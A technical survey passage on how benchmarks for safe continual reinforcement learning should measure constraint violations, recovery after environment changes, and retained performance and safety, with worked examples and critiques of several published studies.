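The spiking controller has an excess of 400 in the first phase, 500 in the second and 150 in the third. The 400 in the first phase comes from learning the task, so only 650 of the 1,050 follows a change. A benchmark should report the two amounts separately, because otherwise a controller that learns slowly at the start will seem to adapt badly.

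This measure doesn't distinguish a few severe violations from many mild ones. An excess of 3.5 in all 300 episodes would also total 1,050. The share of episodes above the limit would differ, at 100% instead of 11.7%. But an episode with a cost of 11 raises that share as much as one with a cost of 60.

The worst episode shows how severe the violations got, but it depends heavily on luck and tends to get worse as the number of episodes grows. The mean of the worst 10% of episodes (conditional value at risk) is more stable. Averaging only the worst episodes can also reveal two kinds of behaviour that the overall mean hides. In one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, the final controllers trained with TRPO-Lag had a mean cost of 11.61, but the worst half of their episodes averaged 23.23, so the other half must have had a mean cost near zero.

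Random variation between episodes can also inflate the positive-part violation. Suppose a controller's behaviour never changes, but its cost is 0 in half of its episodes and 18 in the other half. Its expected cost is 9, so it satisfies a soft constraint of 10. But each bad episode adds 8 to the positive-part violation, for a total of about 1,200 over 300 episodes, which is worse than the spiking controller's total.

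*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) avoids this in its theory by using each policy's expected cost, which a benchmark can only estimate. A benchmark can do so by averaging costs over all episodes collected with the same policy, or over short blocks of episodes, before calculating the excess. With blocks of ten, the spiking controller's violation falls only slightly, from 1,050 to 1,025, because one block mixes five bad episodes with five good ones. Blocks must not extend across a change point.

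The benchmark should calculate how far each run's cost exceeds the limit before averaging across random seeds. If one run's cost is 20 above the limit in a given episode and another's is 20 below, their average equals the limit and hides the violation.

For a hard constraint, none of this averaging is appropriate, because a single violation is a failure.

### How long each violation lasts

An episode with 60 unsafe steps might contain one long violation or dozens of brief ones. Eckel and colleagues proposed *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC) to tell these apart. The calculation goes as follows:

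1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Take the highest of these values among the episodes in each *rollout*, which is the batch of experience the controller collects between updates.
3. Divide training into thirds. Within each third, keep only the worst rollouts, usually the worst 10%.
4. Average the values that remain.

To apply this to the spiking controller, suppose that each episode has 100 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and each rollout is one episode. The thirds of training then match the phases. If the unsafe steps in each episode are consecutive, EMCC is 0.30, 0.60 and 0.225. If they are spread out as evenly as possible, the costs are the same but EMCC is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01.

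Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on Circle2D, a small task in which the reward increases towards the middle of a forbidden circle. On the hardest version, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of its worst episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50. Eckel and colleagues concluded that CPO explored more safely.

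CPO's violations during training were shorter than WCSAC's, but its final controllers had a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5. WCSAC's final controllers had a mean cost of 0.01.

This problem is even clearer with TRPO-Lag, which had the lowest EMCC in the last third on the same task, 0.19, but a final cost of 9.00. It had learned to take a short path through the forbidden area. EMCC has no cost limit, so a controller can score well by breaking the rule briefly in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and suggest reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

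EMCC also depends on the number of episodes per rollout. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected at least ten episodes per rollout, and the other algorithms collected one. Suppose that one episode in 100 is unsafe for 60% of its length and the rest are perfectly safe. EMCC over the worst 10% is about 0.06 with one episode per rollout and about 0.57 with ten, although the controller behaves identically. This can't explain CPO's advantage over WCSAC, because larger rollouts raise EMCC and so make CPO look less safe. But a benchmark that compares algorithms should use the same number of episodes per rollout for all of them.

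These experiments used three seeds and tasks with fixed dynamics. For a benchmark with changes, it makes more sense to calculate the longest unsafe run for each phase than for each third of training, because one third could include the end of a quiet phase and the start of a dangerous one.

### Cost and recovery after a change

A fixed window after each change covers the period when adaptation matters most. In the first 20 episodes, the spiking controller's mean cost is 32.0 in phase B and 13.75 in the second phase A, so it exceeds the limit both times. However, the result depends on the window's length. Over 50 episodes, the means are 15.2 and 8.5, and the controller is within the limit after the second change.

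The positive-part violation within the window is less sensitive to the window's length. It is 500 after the first change and 150 after the second for any window that includes all the bad episodes. Builders should choose the window before seeing the results and make it shorter than the phases so that it contains only one change. If episodes can end early, they should measure the window in steps, because twenty episodes might contain 20,000 steps for a healthy robot but only 2,000 for an injured one that keeps falling.

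*Recovery time* is the time until cost stays within the limit. The strictest version requires cost to stay there for the rest of the phase, which gives 10 episodes after the first change and 5 after the second. But a single late violation can greatly increase this number, e.g. from 10 to 90 if the 90th episode of phase B had a cost of 11. A more practical rule requires a set number of consecutive episodes within the limit, such as 20.

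Some runs may not recover before the next change. Leaving them out of the average recovery time favors controllers that often fail to recover. If five of a controller's runs recover after 10 episodes and five never recover, its average over the successful runs is 10, so it looks better than a controller that always recovers after 30. Reporting the share of runs that have recovered after 10, 30 and 100 episodes is safer.

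Recovery time also does not measure severity, since ten episodes at cost 11 count the same as ten at cost 60. It therefore works best alongside the positive-part violation.

### What mathematical guarantees allow

Several algorithms have proven bounds on their total violation. How much those bounds guarantee after a change depends on whether they measure signed or positive-part violation.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies processes in which the dynamics, rewards and constraints can all change between episodes. Its measure adds up the signed violations over the whole run and only then replaces a negative total with zero. On this measure, the spiking controller has no violation, because 84 episodes at cost 4 are enough to cancel its excess of 500 in phase B, and the phase has 90.

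They give two reasons for this choice. First, in applications such as supply chains and energy systems, supply and demand often only need to balance over time. Second, when the constraint changes in unknown ways, a controller may be unable to satisfy it in every episode. The second reason applies to a robot that loses a leg, but the first generally doesn't, because operating safely at other times doesn't undo a crash.

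In the simplest version of their result, with a finite number of states and actions, the guarantee has roughly this form:

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}(C_m-d_m)\Big)\;\lesssim\;M^{2/3}B^{1/3}.$$

Here C_m is the expected cost of the policy used in episode m, d_m is the limit in that episode, and B measures how much the environment and its best policy change over the run. The formula omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem and how easily the constraint can be met.

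If B stays fixed while the run grows from 1,000 episodes to a million, the bound on total violation grows by a factor of 100, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls to a tenth of its earlier value. But if the environment keeps changing at regular intervals, as it does in many continual learning benchmarks, a longer run includes more changes. B and the bound on total violation then both grow in proportion to M, so the average violation is not guaranteed to shrink.

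The algorithm also has to know B, or an upper limit on it, in advance. It needs to know either how much the constraint changes within each section of the run or that some policy can always satisfy the constraint by a given margin. A benchmark that gave the algorithm no information about changes would break these assumptions.

The algorithm handles change by resetting its policy to random actions at fixed intervals and relearning. It also periodically discards old data. Each reset could cause another burst of violations, which the guarantee allows if later episodes are safe enough. Resetting also erases what the policy had learned about earlier conditions, so an algorithm can meet this kind of guarantee while forgetting those conditions completely.

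Zuo and colleagues instead use positive-part violation, which they call strong violation. They argue that some harms, such as thermal stress on power equipment or a dangerous dose of anaesthetic, can't be averaged out. Both papers use energy as an example, but the harms differ. A surplus of electricity can make up for an earlier shortage, but later cooling doesn't repair a transformer that has overheated.

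The FlexDOME algorithm starts with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as it learns more about the environment. This keeps the total positive-part violation nearly constant, however long the run lasts. For the earlier methods in the comparison, the bounds grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. FlexDOME's total violation can still be large, because its bound also depends on the numbers of states and actions and the length of an episode.

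The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee on reward. FlexDOME's bound on lost reward grows with the number of episodes to the power 5/6, compared with the power 1/2 for the best earlier methods. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100,000 and 1,000.

The result also assumes that the environment's dynamics, reward and constraint stay the same, and that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A change to the robot breaks the first assumption after the safety margin has shrunk, when the algorithm's estimates still come from the old robot. If the benchmark announced every change, the algorithm could restart with a full safety margin, and the guarantee would apply separately to each phase. But total violation could still grow with the number of changes, and the controller would have to relearn every condition from scratch.

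### Driving studies from 2026

Tomashevskiy published four papers in 2026 that measure safety under changing conditions in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. All four include a highway-merging task. For each paper, the table compares the full method with the controller without any safety method. For adjustment speed, it shows the only measure on which the full method beat the partial versions.

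| Study | Driving tasks | What changes | Seeds | Violations without and with the method | Return without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive constraints | Merging | Traffic density, driver aggressiveness, sensor noise | 10 (30 runs) | 165.10 and 1.55 unsafe steps | 177.56 and 109.70 |
| Runtime thresholds | Merging, highway, intersection, racetrack | Traffic density and how vehicles interact, at four levels | Not given | 8.22% and 0.69% collision rate | Not reported |
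| Adjustment speed | Merging | Type of traffic, with a 50% chance of a switch at every step | 10 | 6.90% and 4.40% of steps in the 1,000 after a switch | Not reported |
| Forecast context | Merging, with the other three as extra tests | Type of traffic, with a 30% chance of a switch between episodes in the results shown | 3 | 17.52% and 0.21% collision rate | 10.47 and 11.73 |

**Adaptive constraints.** Tomashevskiy tested a safety layer that adapts its rules to traffic, for example by requiring larger gaps when the road is busy. A version with fixed rules had 4.76 unsafe steps and a return of 119.48. The fixed rules account for about 98% of the reduction in violations. Adapting the rules removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the return by another 8%.

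The comparison also gives the adaptive version an information advantage, because it reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. In effect, it is told the details of every change, so the experiment can't show how well it would work if it had to detect changes from its sensors.

The reported spread also needs checking. The paper gives the adaptive result as 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. If each run produced a whole number of unsafe steps, the standard deviation would be at least about 0.5. Each run's figure may be an average over several episodes, but the paper doesn't explain this. The counts also cover the whole evaluation, so they don't show whether violations happened just after a change.

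**Runtime thresholds.** In Tomashevskiy (2026), *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, a shield turns an episode's cost budget into a limit for each step. It divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then lowers the result in dense or rapidly changing traffic. It blocks any action whose predicted cost exceeds this limit.

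Much like signed violation, this rule lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the basic limit starts at 0.1 per step. After 90 steps without any cost, it has risen to 1.0, and on the last step it could reach 10. If the traffic became more dangerous near the end of an episode that had been safe until then, the shield could permit its highest-cost actions at that point, unless the tightening for traffic was strong enough to prevent it.

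The experiment applied the shield to a controller that had already learned to drive, so it doesn't measure how safe a controller is while it adapts by learning. It also doesn't report return, so excessive braking could account for part of the improvement.

Some of the published figures appear to contain copying errors. In the merging task, the unshielded controller's collision rates at the three levels of changing traffic are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. Its minimum distances to other vehicles have the same leading digits (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41) and identical error margins. These collision rates contribute to the headline reduction of 91.6%, so that figure is worth recalculating from the original data before relying on it.

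*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) comes closest to measuring what happens after a change. Its method predicts how much the traffic is about to change and compares this with changes the controller has recovered from before. If the predicted change is too large, the method penalises risky actions during learning, blocks them with a shield, or does both.

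The study uses three measures:

- *EarlyViol* is the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a switch.
- *TailViol* is the share from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch.
- *PeakRisk* is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

These measures would work well if each type of traffic lasted for more than 5,000 steps, but in the main experiment the traffic has a 50% chance of switching at each step. The 1,000 steps after a switch therefore contain about 500 more switches, and EarlyViol is close to an average over the whole run. Accordingly, the unprotected controller's EarlyViol (0.0690) and TailViol (0.0698) are nearly equal. Even in the calmest setting tested, with a 1% chance of a switch at each step, those 1,000 steps contain about ten more switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measures don't describe recovery from an isolated switch.

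| Version | EarlyViol | PeakRisk | TailViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0690 | 0.0840 | 0.0698 |
| Learning penalty only | 0.0560 | 0.0415 | 0.0598 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 | 0.0335 | 0.0308 |
| Both | 0.0440 | 0.0535 | 0.0402 |

Two of these rows conflict with the definitions. PeakRisk is the maximum over all windows of 1,000 steps, and EarlyViol is an average over some of those windows. That average can't exceed the maximum, yet EarlyViol is higher than PeakRisk for the learning penalty alone and for the shield alone. The figures can't all come from applying the published formulas to the same runs.

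The experiment provides some evidence that the full method reduced violations under rapidly changing traffic, since its 95% interval for EarlyViol doesn't overlap with the unprotected controller's. It provides very little evidence about how quickly the controller adapted. Training also lasted only 20,000 steps, and without a return there is no way to tell how much the extra safety reduced driving performance.

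*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies driving in traffic conditions that change only between episodes. The method infers the current conditions from the first few moments of an episode and forecasts those of later episodes. It then cautiously predicts the car's distance to other vehicles and rejects manoeuvres that might bring it too close.

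Without the safety method, the controllers collided more often as changes became more frequent. The collision rate for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, rose from 5.55% under fixed conditions to 19.12% when conditions had a 50% chance of changing between episodes. With the method, DQN's collision rate stayed below 1% throughout. When changes were most frequent, DQN's return was slightly lower with the method than without it (8.79 against 8.98), while PPO's was higher (8.97 against 7.76).

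The most useful results come from adding parts of the method one at a time, with a 30% chance of a change:

| Version | Collision rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast, without calibrated uncertainty | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting alone made only a modest difference. The largest proportional improvement came from adding a calibrated margin for forecast errors. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being suitably cautious about the next conditions, more than from predicting them accurately. This hypothesis is worth testing, but three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion.

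The summary across tasks appears to mislabel some results. For merging, it lists average collision rates of 14.76% without the method and 1.88% with it. But the detailed merging results average 11.76% and 0.34%, which the summary lists for the highway task.

Because changes happened only between episodes, comparing the first episode after a change with later ones would have been easy. The study doesn't report this comparison, so collisions could be concentrated just after changes even if the overall collision rate is low.

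These studies suggest that a safety layer can greatly reduce collisions when traffic varies. They all use the same simulator, and none compares its method with an established safe learning algorithm that has a cost limit. None reports how far a limit was exceeded or how long recovery took after a single change. They change the traffic around the car and the quality of its sensors, so they provide no direct evidence about how controllers perform when the machine they control is damaged.

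### Which figures to report

Four figures per phase are enough for most benchmarks with a soft constraint. For the spiking controller, they would look like this:

| Phase | Mean cost (limit 10) | Positive-part violation | Worst episode | Episodes until within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, initial learning | 10.0 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| B, after the first change | 9.6 | 500 | 60 | 10 |
| Second A, re-entry | 6.75 | 150 | 40 | 5 |

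The mean cost shows whether the controller met the constraint as the benchmark defines it. The other three measures show how much the controller exceeded the limit, how severe the worst case was and how long it took to recover. If long violations are especially harmful, the benchmark should also report the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

When a constraint is hard, a benchmark should mainly report how many episodes had any violation and how severe the worst violation was. The mean cost matters much less.

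Each violation figure should come with its spread across seeds, the number of runs that never recovered, and the return over the same period. The same figures for an informed controller can show how much of the violation was avoidable.

Finally, researchers should publish the cost and length of every episode and mark the change points. For the example run, that is only 300 rows of data. Anyone who prefers a different limit, window or definition of recovery can then recalculate the results without repeating the experiment.

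## Measuring retained performance and retained safety

In the example run, condition A comes back after a phase of B, and the controller's cost jumps to 40 per episode for five episodes. Suppose its return rises from 0 to 900 during the first visit to A, is 600 for those five episodes, and is 900 again after that. The controller has lost some performance, but the size of the measured loss depends on the formula.

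### The Continual World scores

Many later papers use three formulas from Continual World, the robot arm benchmark by Wołczyk and colleagues. In these formulas, p_i(t) is the success rate in condition i at time t. A run has N conditions of Δ steps each, so it ends at T = NΔ.

*Average performance* is the mean success rate over all conditions at the end of the run:

$$P(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(T).$$

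*Forgetting* compares success in a condition when its training ended, at step iΔ, with success at the end of the run:

$$F_i=p_i(i\Delta)-p_i(T).$$

If success falls from 0.9 to 0.6, forgetting is 0.3. Negative forgetting means the controller improved in an old condition while training on others. This is usually called *backward transfer*, but papers use the term inconsistently. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports a "backward transfer" for which lower is better, so it measures forgetting. Coursey and colleagues call an improvement on re-entry "backward transfer" in 2025 and "forward transfer" in 2026.

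*Forward transfer* normally means faster learning of a new condition because of earlier ones:

$$FT_i=\frac{AUC_i-AUC_i^b}{1-AUC_i^b}.$$

AUC_i is the controller's average success rate during phase i. AUC_i^b is the same average for a reference controller that learns only that condition, from scratch. If the reference averages 0.5 and the controller 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2. But if the reference averages 0.9 and the controller 0.8, it is −1, even though the gap is 0.1 in both cases. A few easy conditions can therefore dominate the average forward transfer.

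The three scores need to be read together, as the results on the 20-phase sequence show. Adding final performance to forgetting gives the average success rate at the moment when training on each job ended, which appears here as an extra column:

| Method | Final performance | Forgetting | Success when training ended | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
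| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning, which keeps training without trying to retain anything, learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet and then lost nearly all of them. L2 penalises all weight changes equally, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Perfect Memory replays all past experience. Its forgetting was low, at 0.07, because it had reached a success rate of only 0.19 and had little to forget.

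In the second pass through the ten jobs, each repeated job gets a new output layer, as if the controller had never seen it, so the pass doesn't test re-entry in the usual sense. A builder who wants to test re-entry should restore the controller's old output layer for each job.

Other benchmarks have changed the formulas. Tomilin and colleagues leave the last condition out of average forgetting because the controller has had no time to forget it. With three conditions, their score is 50% higher than Continual World's for the same results. Their formula for average performance also covers the whole run, including the time before the controller encounters a condition. On a four-task sequence, a controller that learned every task instantly and forgot nothing would score only 0.625, assuming it couldn't do any task before training on it. But they report 0.87 for PackNet on four tasks with different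 goals, so that figure probably describes the end of the run.

### Forgetting on re-entry

When a condition recurs, Coursey and colleagues measure forgetting as the average return over the last 20 episodes of the previous visit minus the average over the first 20 episodes after re-entry. In the example run, using only the first five episodes after re-entry gives forgetting of 900 − 600 = 300. Over 20 episodes, the average return after re-entry is 825, so forgetting is only 75. The controller has recovered by the sixth episode, so the 20-episode average includes relearned performance and understates forgetting.

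A single episode has the opposite weakness, because it can be unusually good or bad by chance. The best solution is to save a copy of the controller at the change point, switch off the copy's learning, and run it for 20 or more episodes in the returning condition. The main run can then continue.

A loss of 300 is serious on a task where the best return is 1,000 and trivial where it is 50,000. *Normalised forgetting* therefore divides by how much the controller had learned, which is the gain from its first return to its final one:

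$$\frac{r_{\text{final}}-r_{\text{re-entry}}}{r_{\text{final}}-r_{\text{first}}}.$$

For the example run, this is 300/900, or 0.33. The table compares this run with two controllers that barely learn. Its last two columns use a fixed scale on which a motionless controller scores 0 and a good reference controller scores 1,000.

| Controller | First return | Final return | Re-entry return | Normalised forgetting | Forgetting on the fixed scale | Re-entry return on the fixed scale |
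|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 0 | 900 | 600 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Weak controller 1 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| Weak controller 2 | 20 | 25 | 40 | −3.00 | −0.015 | 0.040 |

Normalised forgetting ranks both weak controllers above the one that learned the task. The second weak controller scores −3 because its chance improvement of 15 is three times its total gain of 5.

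On the robot arm benchmark of Coursey and colleagues, the algorithm with the best normalised forgetting, −0.618, had a success rate of 0.01. Their 2025 paper instead divided forgetting by the size of the last return, and two controllers that had been slow to learn the intact ant scored −402% and −507% on it.

A fixed denominator removes these extreme values but doesn't correct the ranking, because a controller that learned nothing still has almost nothing to forget. Re-entry return on the fixed scale does rank the three controllers correctly.

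A minimum-competence rule also works. The benchmark could calculate forgetting only if the controller reached at least half of the reference controller's return, which is 500 here. It would then label both weak controllers "not learned" instead of scoring them. The benchmark has to report how often that happens, because otherwise a controller could improve its average by failing to learn the conditions it would have forgotten.

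The fixed scale needs two anchors in each condition. COOM uses a random controller and a fully trained one. Zhou and colleagues use a failure floor and a scripted expert, which have the advantage of not depending on the choice of learning algorithm. In a safety benchmark, the upper anchor must stay within the cost limit, as the "best" return does in the formal problem.

### Waiting for re-entry or testing a copy

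A benchmark can wait for an old condition to return and test the controller then. It can also regularly copy the controller, freeze the copy's learning and test it in old conditions in a separate simulator, which measures a different aspect of retention.

Waiting to test a controller until an earlier phase returns needs no extra simulation and, unlike tests with learning switched off, shows how the controller recovers. But it gives only one measurement per return and doesn't show when the skill was lost. If phase A returns after three other phases, the controller could have lost the skill during any of them.

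Testing frozen copies of the controller during training shows the loss as it happens, but can take a lot of simulation. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested controllers every 15 training steps for the first 30,000 steps of each phase and every 250 steps after that. Each test ran 15 episodes in each of three conditions, or three test episodes per training step during the first 30,000 steps. This is practical for balancing a pole, but a half-cheetah with 1,000-step episodes would need 3,000 test steps per training step.

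A schedule that needs less simulation is enough for most robots. The controllers that Coursey and colleagues compare collect a batch of experience and then update, so testing more than once per update is pointless. With three conditions and phases of a million steps, a benchmark builder could test the two conditions not in use after each of the first ten updates and ten more times during the rest of the phase. At five episodes per condition, this adds 200,000 test steps per phase, or 20% more simulation.

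The tests must not affect the run. They need their own random seeds, and the training algorithm must not receive their data. The tested copy of the controller should keep the random variation in its actions if the main controller uses it, because a test without that variation will underestimate the cost when an old condition returns. The benchmark also has to give the copy the same notification that the controller would get. If only the copy receives a label for the old condition, it may do well in tests even though the controller fails when that condition returns.

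### The stability gap

Frequent tests can also catch the stability gap, the temporary drop in old skills just after a change. Suppose frozen copies from the example run gave these results in condition A:

| Time of test | Return in A | Cost in A |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first visit to A | 900 | 5 |
| 10 episodes into B | 200 | 50 |
| End of B | 600 | 40 |

The skill collapsed soon after the change and then partly recovered, even though the controller was training only in B. Without the middle test, the skill would seem to decline gradually from 900 to 600.

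De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found this pattern in image recognition and named it. They trained networks on a sequence of tasks and tested them after every update. For one measure, they took the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it and averaged these minimums. With 100 kinds of image divided into 20 tasks, a network that replayed stored examples finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum on earlier tasks was 0.5%. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the average minimum appeared to be 3.6%, because the tests missed the worst moments.

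*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same drop in an image network that trained on all the data from every task so far, so the drop can occur even without a shortage of old data.

Pusch and colleagues then looked for the gap in reinforcement learning. They made three conditions of each of two pole-balancing tasks by multiplying the four sensor readings by a different random matrix in each condition. The matrices preserve distances and angles, so no information is lost, and the physics stays the same. The controller also receives a label for the condition.

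As each new condition arrived, the controller kept training on all the earlier ones, with equal amounts of data from each. Even so, the performance of all four algorithms in an old condition dropped sharply after at least one change, then partly or fully recovered. The result held over 50 random seeds per algorithm. It also held when the researchers kept the stored experience and the optimiser's state across changes, so resetting them wasn't the cause.

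They also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those before and after each phase. For SAC and a version of it for discrete actions, these intermediate networks did almost as well in the first condition as the networks at either end, so there was a path without a large drop in performance, but training didn't follow it. For DQN and DDPG, there were large drops along the straight line too.

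This is good evidence that the gap exists in reinforcement learning, but only for small tasks with no safety cost and no change in dynamics. The gap may differ in size or duration for a six-jointed robot with a missing leg.

If it does, the controller can forget more after a short phase than after a long one. In the example run, A returns after 100 episodes of B, when the controller can earn 600 in A. If the operator had repaired the robot after ten episodes, it would have earned only 200, with a cost of 50. A benchmark with fixed, long phases would not reveal this, so at least one schedule should include a short interruption.

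The lowest test result depends partly on luck. If a builder runs hundreds of small tests, some results will be poor even if the controller never changes. A simple remedy is to save the weights at each test and rerun the worst test with its saved weights on new episodes, since the drop is real if the result is still poor.

### Retained safety

Forgetting scores based on return measure only retained performance, but the formal problem also limits cost in every earlier condition. None of the five measures that Coursey and colleagues use captures the spikes in cost that they saw when a condition recurred.

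The omission matters most when unsafe behaviour increases return. If the controller in the example run had come back to A with a return of 950 and a cost of 40, its forgetting would be −50, an apparent improvement, even though its cost would be four times the cost limit of 10. This is quite plausible on a speed-limit task, because a robot that forgets the speed limit runs faster and gets a higher return.

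Two numbers describe the loss of safety:

- The *rise in cost* is the cost on re-entry minus the cost at the end of the previous visit. In the example run it is 40 − 5 = 35.
- The *excess on re-entry* is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. Here it is 40 − 10 = 30.

The excess shows whether the controller meets the formal requirement, while the rise shows whether it got worse. A controller whose cost goes from 1 to 9 has become less safe but still complies. One whose cost was 40 both times violates the constraint but shows no rise, because it had never learned to satisfy the constraint and so could not have forgotten it.

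The measured excess also depends on the time window. Over the first 20 episodes after re-entry, the mean cost is 13.75, so the excess shrinks from 30 to 3.75. Testing a frozen copy at the change point avoids this problem too.

A benchmark can also apply the formal problem directly by checking each earlier condition at the end of every phase. With a tolerance of 100 and a limit of 10, the controller in the example run must earn a return of at least 800 at a cost of at most 10 to pass in A, and it fails both tests. The share of earlier conditions in which a controller passes both tests is a good summary score, as long as the "best" return comes from a reference controller that stays within the limit. If it came from the controller's own first visit, a controller that learned nothing would have only a low return to match.

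Safety tests need more episodes than return tests because violations can be rare. If a controller breaks the constraint in one episode out of 20, there is a 77% chance that five test episodes will include no violations. It takes about 60 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Small tests after each update and one large test at the end of each phase are a reasonable compromise.

The field has no settled name for this measure. The closest published term is "catastrophic forgetting of safety constraints", which *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses when a controller becomes unsafe in its original task after adapting to a new one. The paper tests for this in grid worlds small enough to list every state in which some action is dangerous. The controller counts as safe if its preferred action is safe in all of those states.

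This check is much more thorough than sampling episodes because it covers dangerous states that the controller rarely reaches. It can also give a graded score, the share of dangerous states in which the controller still prefers a safe action. A walking robot has too many states to list, so a builder could instead save a few thousand risky states from the first visit and restart frozen copies of the controller from them.

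SafeAdapt uses the same list to prevent forgetting. It calculates a box around the original network's weights and certifies that every network inside the box prefers safe actions. After each update for the new task, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the boundary. EWC only penalizes such changes, so a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the experiments, SafeAdapt guaranteed safety in the original task, while the penalty-based methods forgot it.

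The guarantee covers the controller's preferred action, so it doesn't apply while the controller explores by choosing other actions at random. Under its definition, an action is also dangerous only if the next state could be unsafe. The designer would therefore have to mark unviable states as unsafe too, such as those in which a vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Anisimov and colleagues also warn that a shield can hide that a controller has forgotten how to act safely. If the shield corrects 2% of the controller's actions at the end of the first visit and 15% on re-entry, there might be no safety violations either time, even though the controller has become much more dangerous. A benchmark should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and also test a frozen copy of the controller without the shield, which is harmless in a simulator.

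### Forgetting or loss of plasticity

A controller can perform poorly after a change because it has forgotten what it learned earlier or because it has lost plasticity. Testing frozen copies of the controller in an old condition, saved as it trains on something else, shows whether it is forgetting. To detect loss of plasticity, evaluators can compare its learning curve in a new condition with that of a fresh network trained for the same number of steps.

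| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Return in an old condition falls during later phases but recovers quickly on re-entry | Forgetting, or failure to recognise the condition |
| Return is low on re-entry and never regains its old level | Forgetting combined with loss of plasticity |
| The controller learns a new condition more slowly than a fresh network | Loss of plasticity, protected weights or harmful transfer |
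| Performance falls in a run without any changes | Loss of plasticity or unstable training |

The Continual World results include a clear example of controllers learning less well when jobs are repeated. Fine-tuning's forward transfer was 0.32 on the first ten jobs but only 0.08 when the same ten were repeated, and PackNet's fell from 0.21 to 0.17, although the jobs should have been easier the second time. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one explanation, but also consider that the setup or the retention methods may have interfered with exploration. Fine-tuning has no retention method, so its decline can't come from protected weights.

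A more direct test uses a condition that isn't on the schedule, such as a half-cheetah with a heavy torso. Each time the intact robot returns, the builder copies the controller, trains the copy on the heavy torso for 200,000 steps, records the learning curve and discards the copy. Copying the controller just before the same condition each time removes one source of variation, though the phase before the copy may still differ. If later copies learn more slowly than earlier ones, the controller is probably losing plasticity. Training four copies and one fresh network takes a million extra steps.

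For EWC, the builder should repeat the test with the penalty switched off. The penalty grows with every condition the controller has to remember, so it can slow learning even in a network that can still learn well. If the copy learns normally without the penalty, the network was still plastic and the penalty was slowing its learning.

Fast relearning also needs a control experiment. In the example run, the controller took 20 episodes to get within the cost limit on its first visit to A and 5 on its second. It may have remembered A, or practice in B could have taught it something useful in both conditions. The builder can check by training another controller only in B and then introducing A. If that controller also needs only 5 episodes, the fast recovery is not evidence of memory.

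### Storing a policy for each condition

A controller can avoid forgetting by saving a separate policy for each condition and never changing it. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves such methods out of its table of forgetting scores because their forgetting is zero by design when the controller knows which condition it is in. The harder problems are finding the right policy when a condition returns and reusing old policies in new conditions.

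Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, address both with a method called AMSC. It starts with a network whose weights never change. Each policy is a *mask* that switches some of those weights off, and the method stores one mask per condition. In a new condition, it works as follows:

1. The controller starts with a new mask and collects states, actions and rewards.
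2. The method summarises these samples as a vector and compares it with the vectors of earlier conditions.
3. It selects the most similar conditions and blends their masks with the new one. If it selects three, the new mask gets a quarter of the weight and the old masks share the rest according to their similarity.
4. Learning changes only the new mask, and the method repeats the comparison as more data arrive.
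5. At the end of the phase, it freezes the blended mask and adds it to the collection.

On a set of decision-tree tasks, AMSC had an average score of 0.94 over training, forward transfer of 0.94 and no forgetting. On grid-world navigation, its average score was 0.73 and its forward transfer was 0.54, again with no forgetting. Controllers that learned every task from scratch also had no forgetting, but averaged only 0.22 and 0.23 on the two benchmarks. Nath and colleagues note that zero forgetting need not mean strong policies. On Continual World, blending by similarity did worse than learning the blend from reward, so similarity may be a less reliable guide for robot control.

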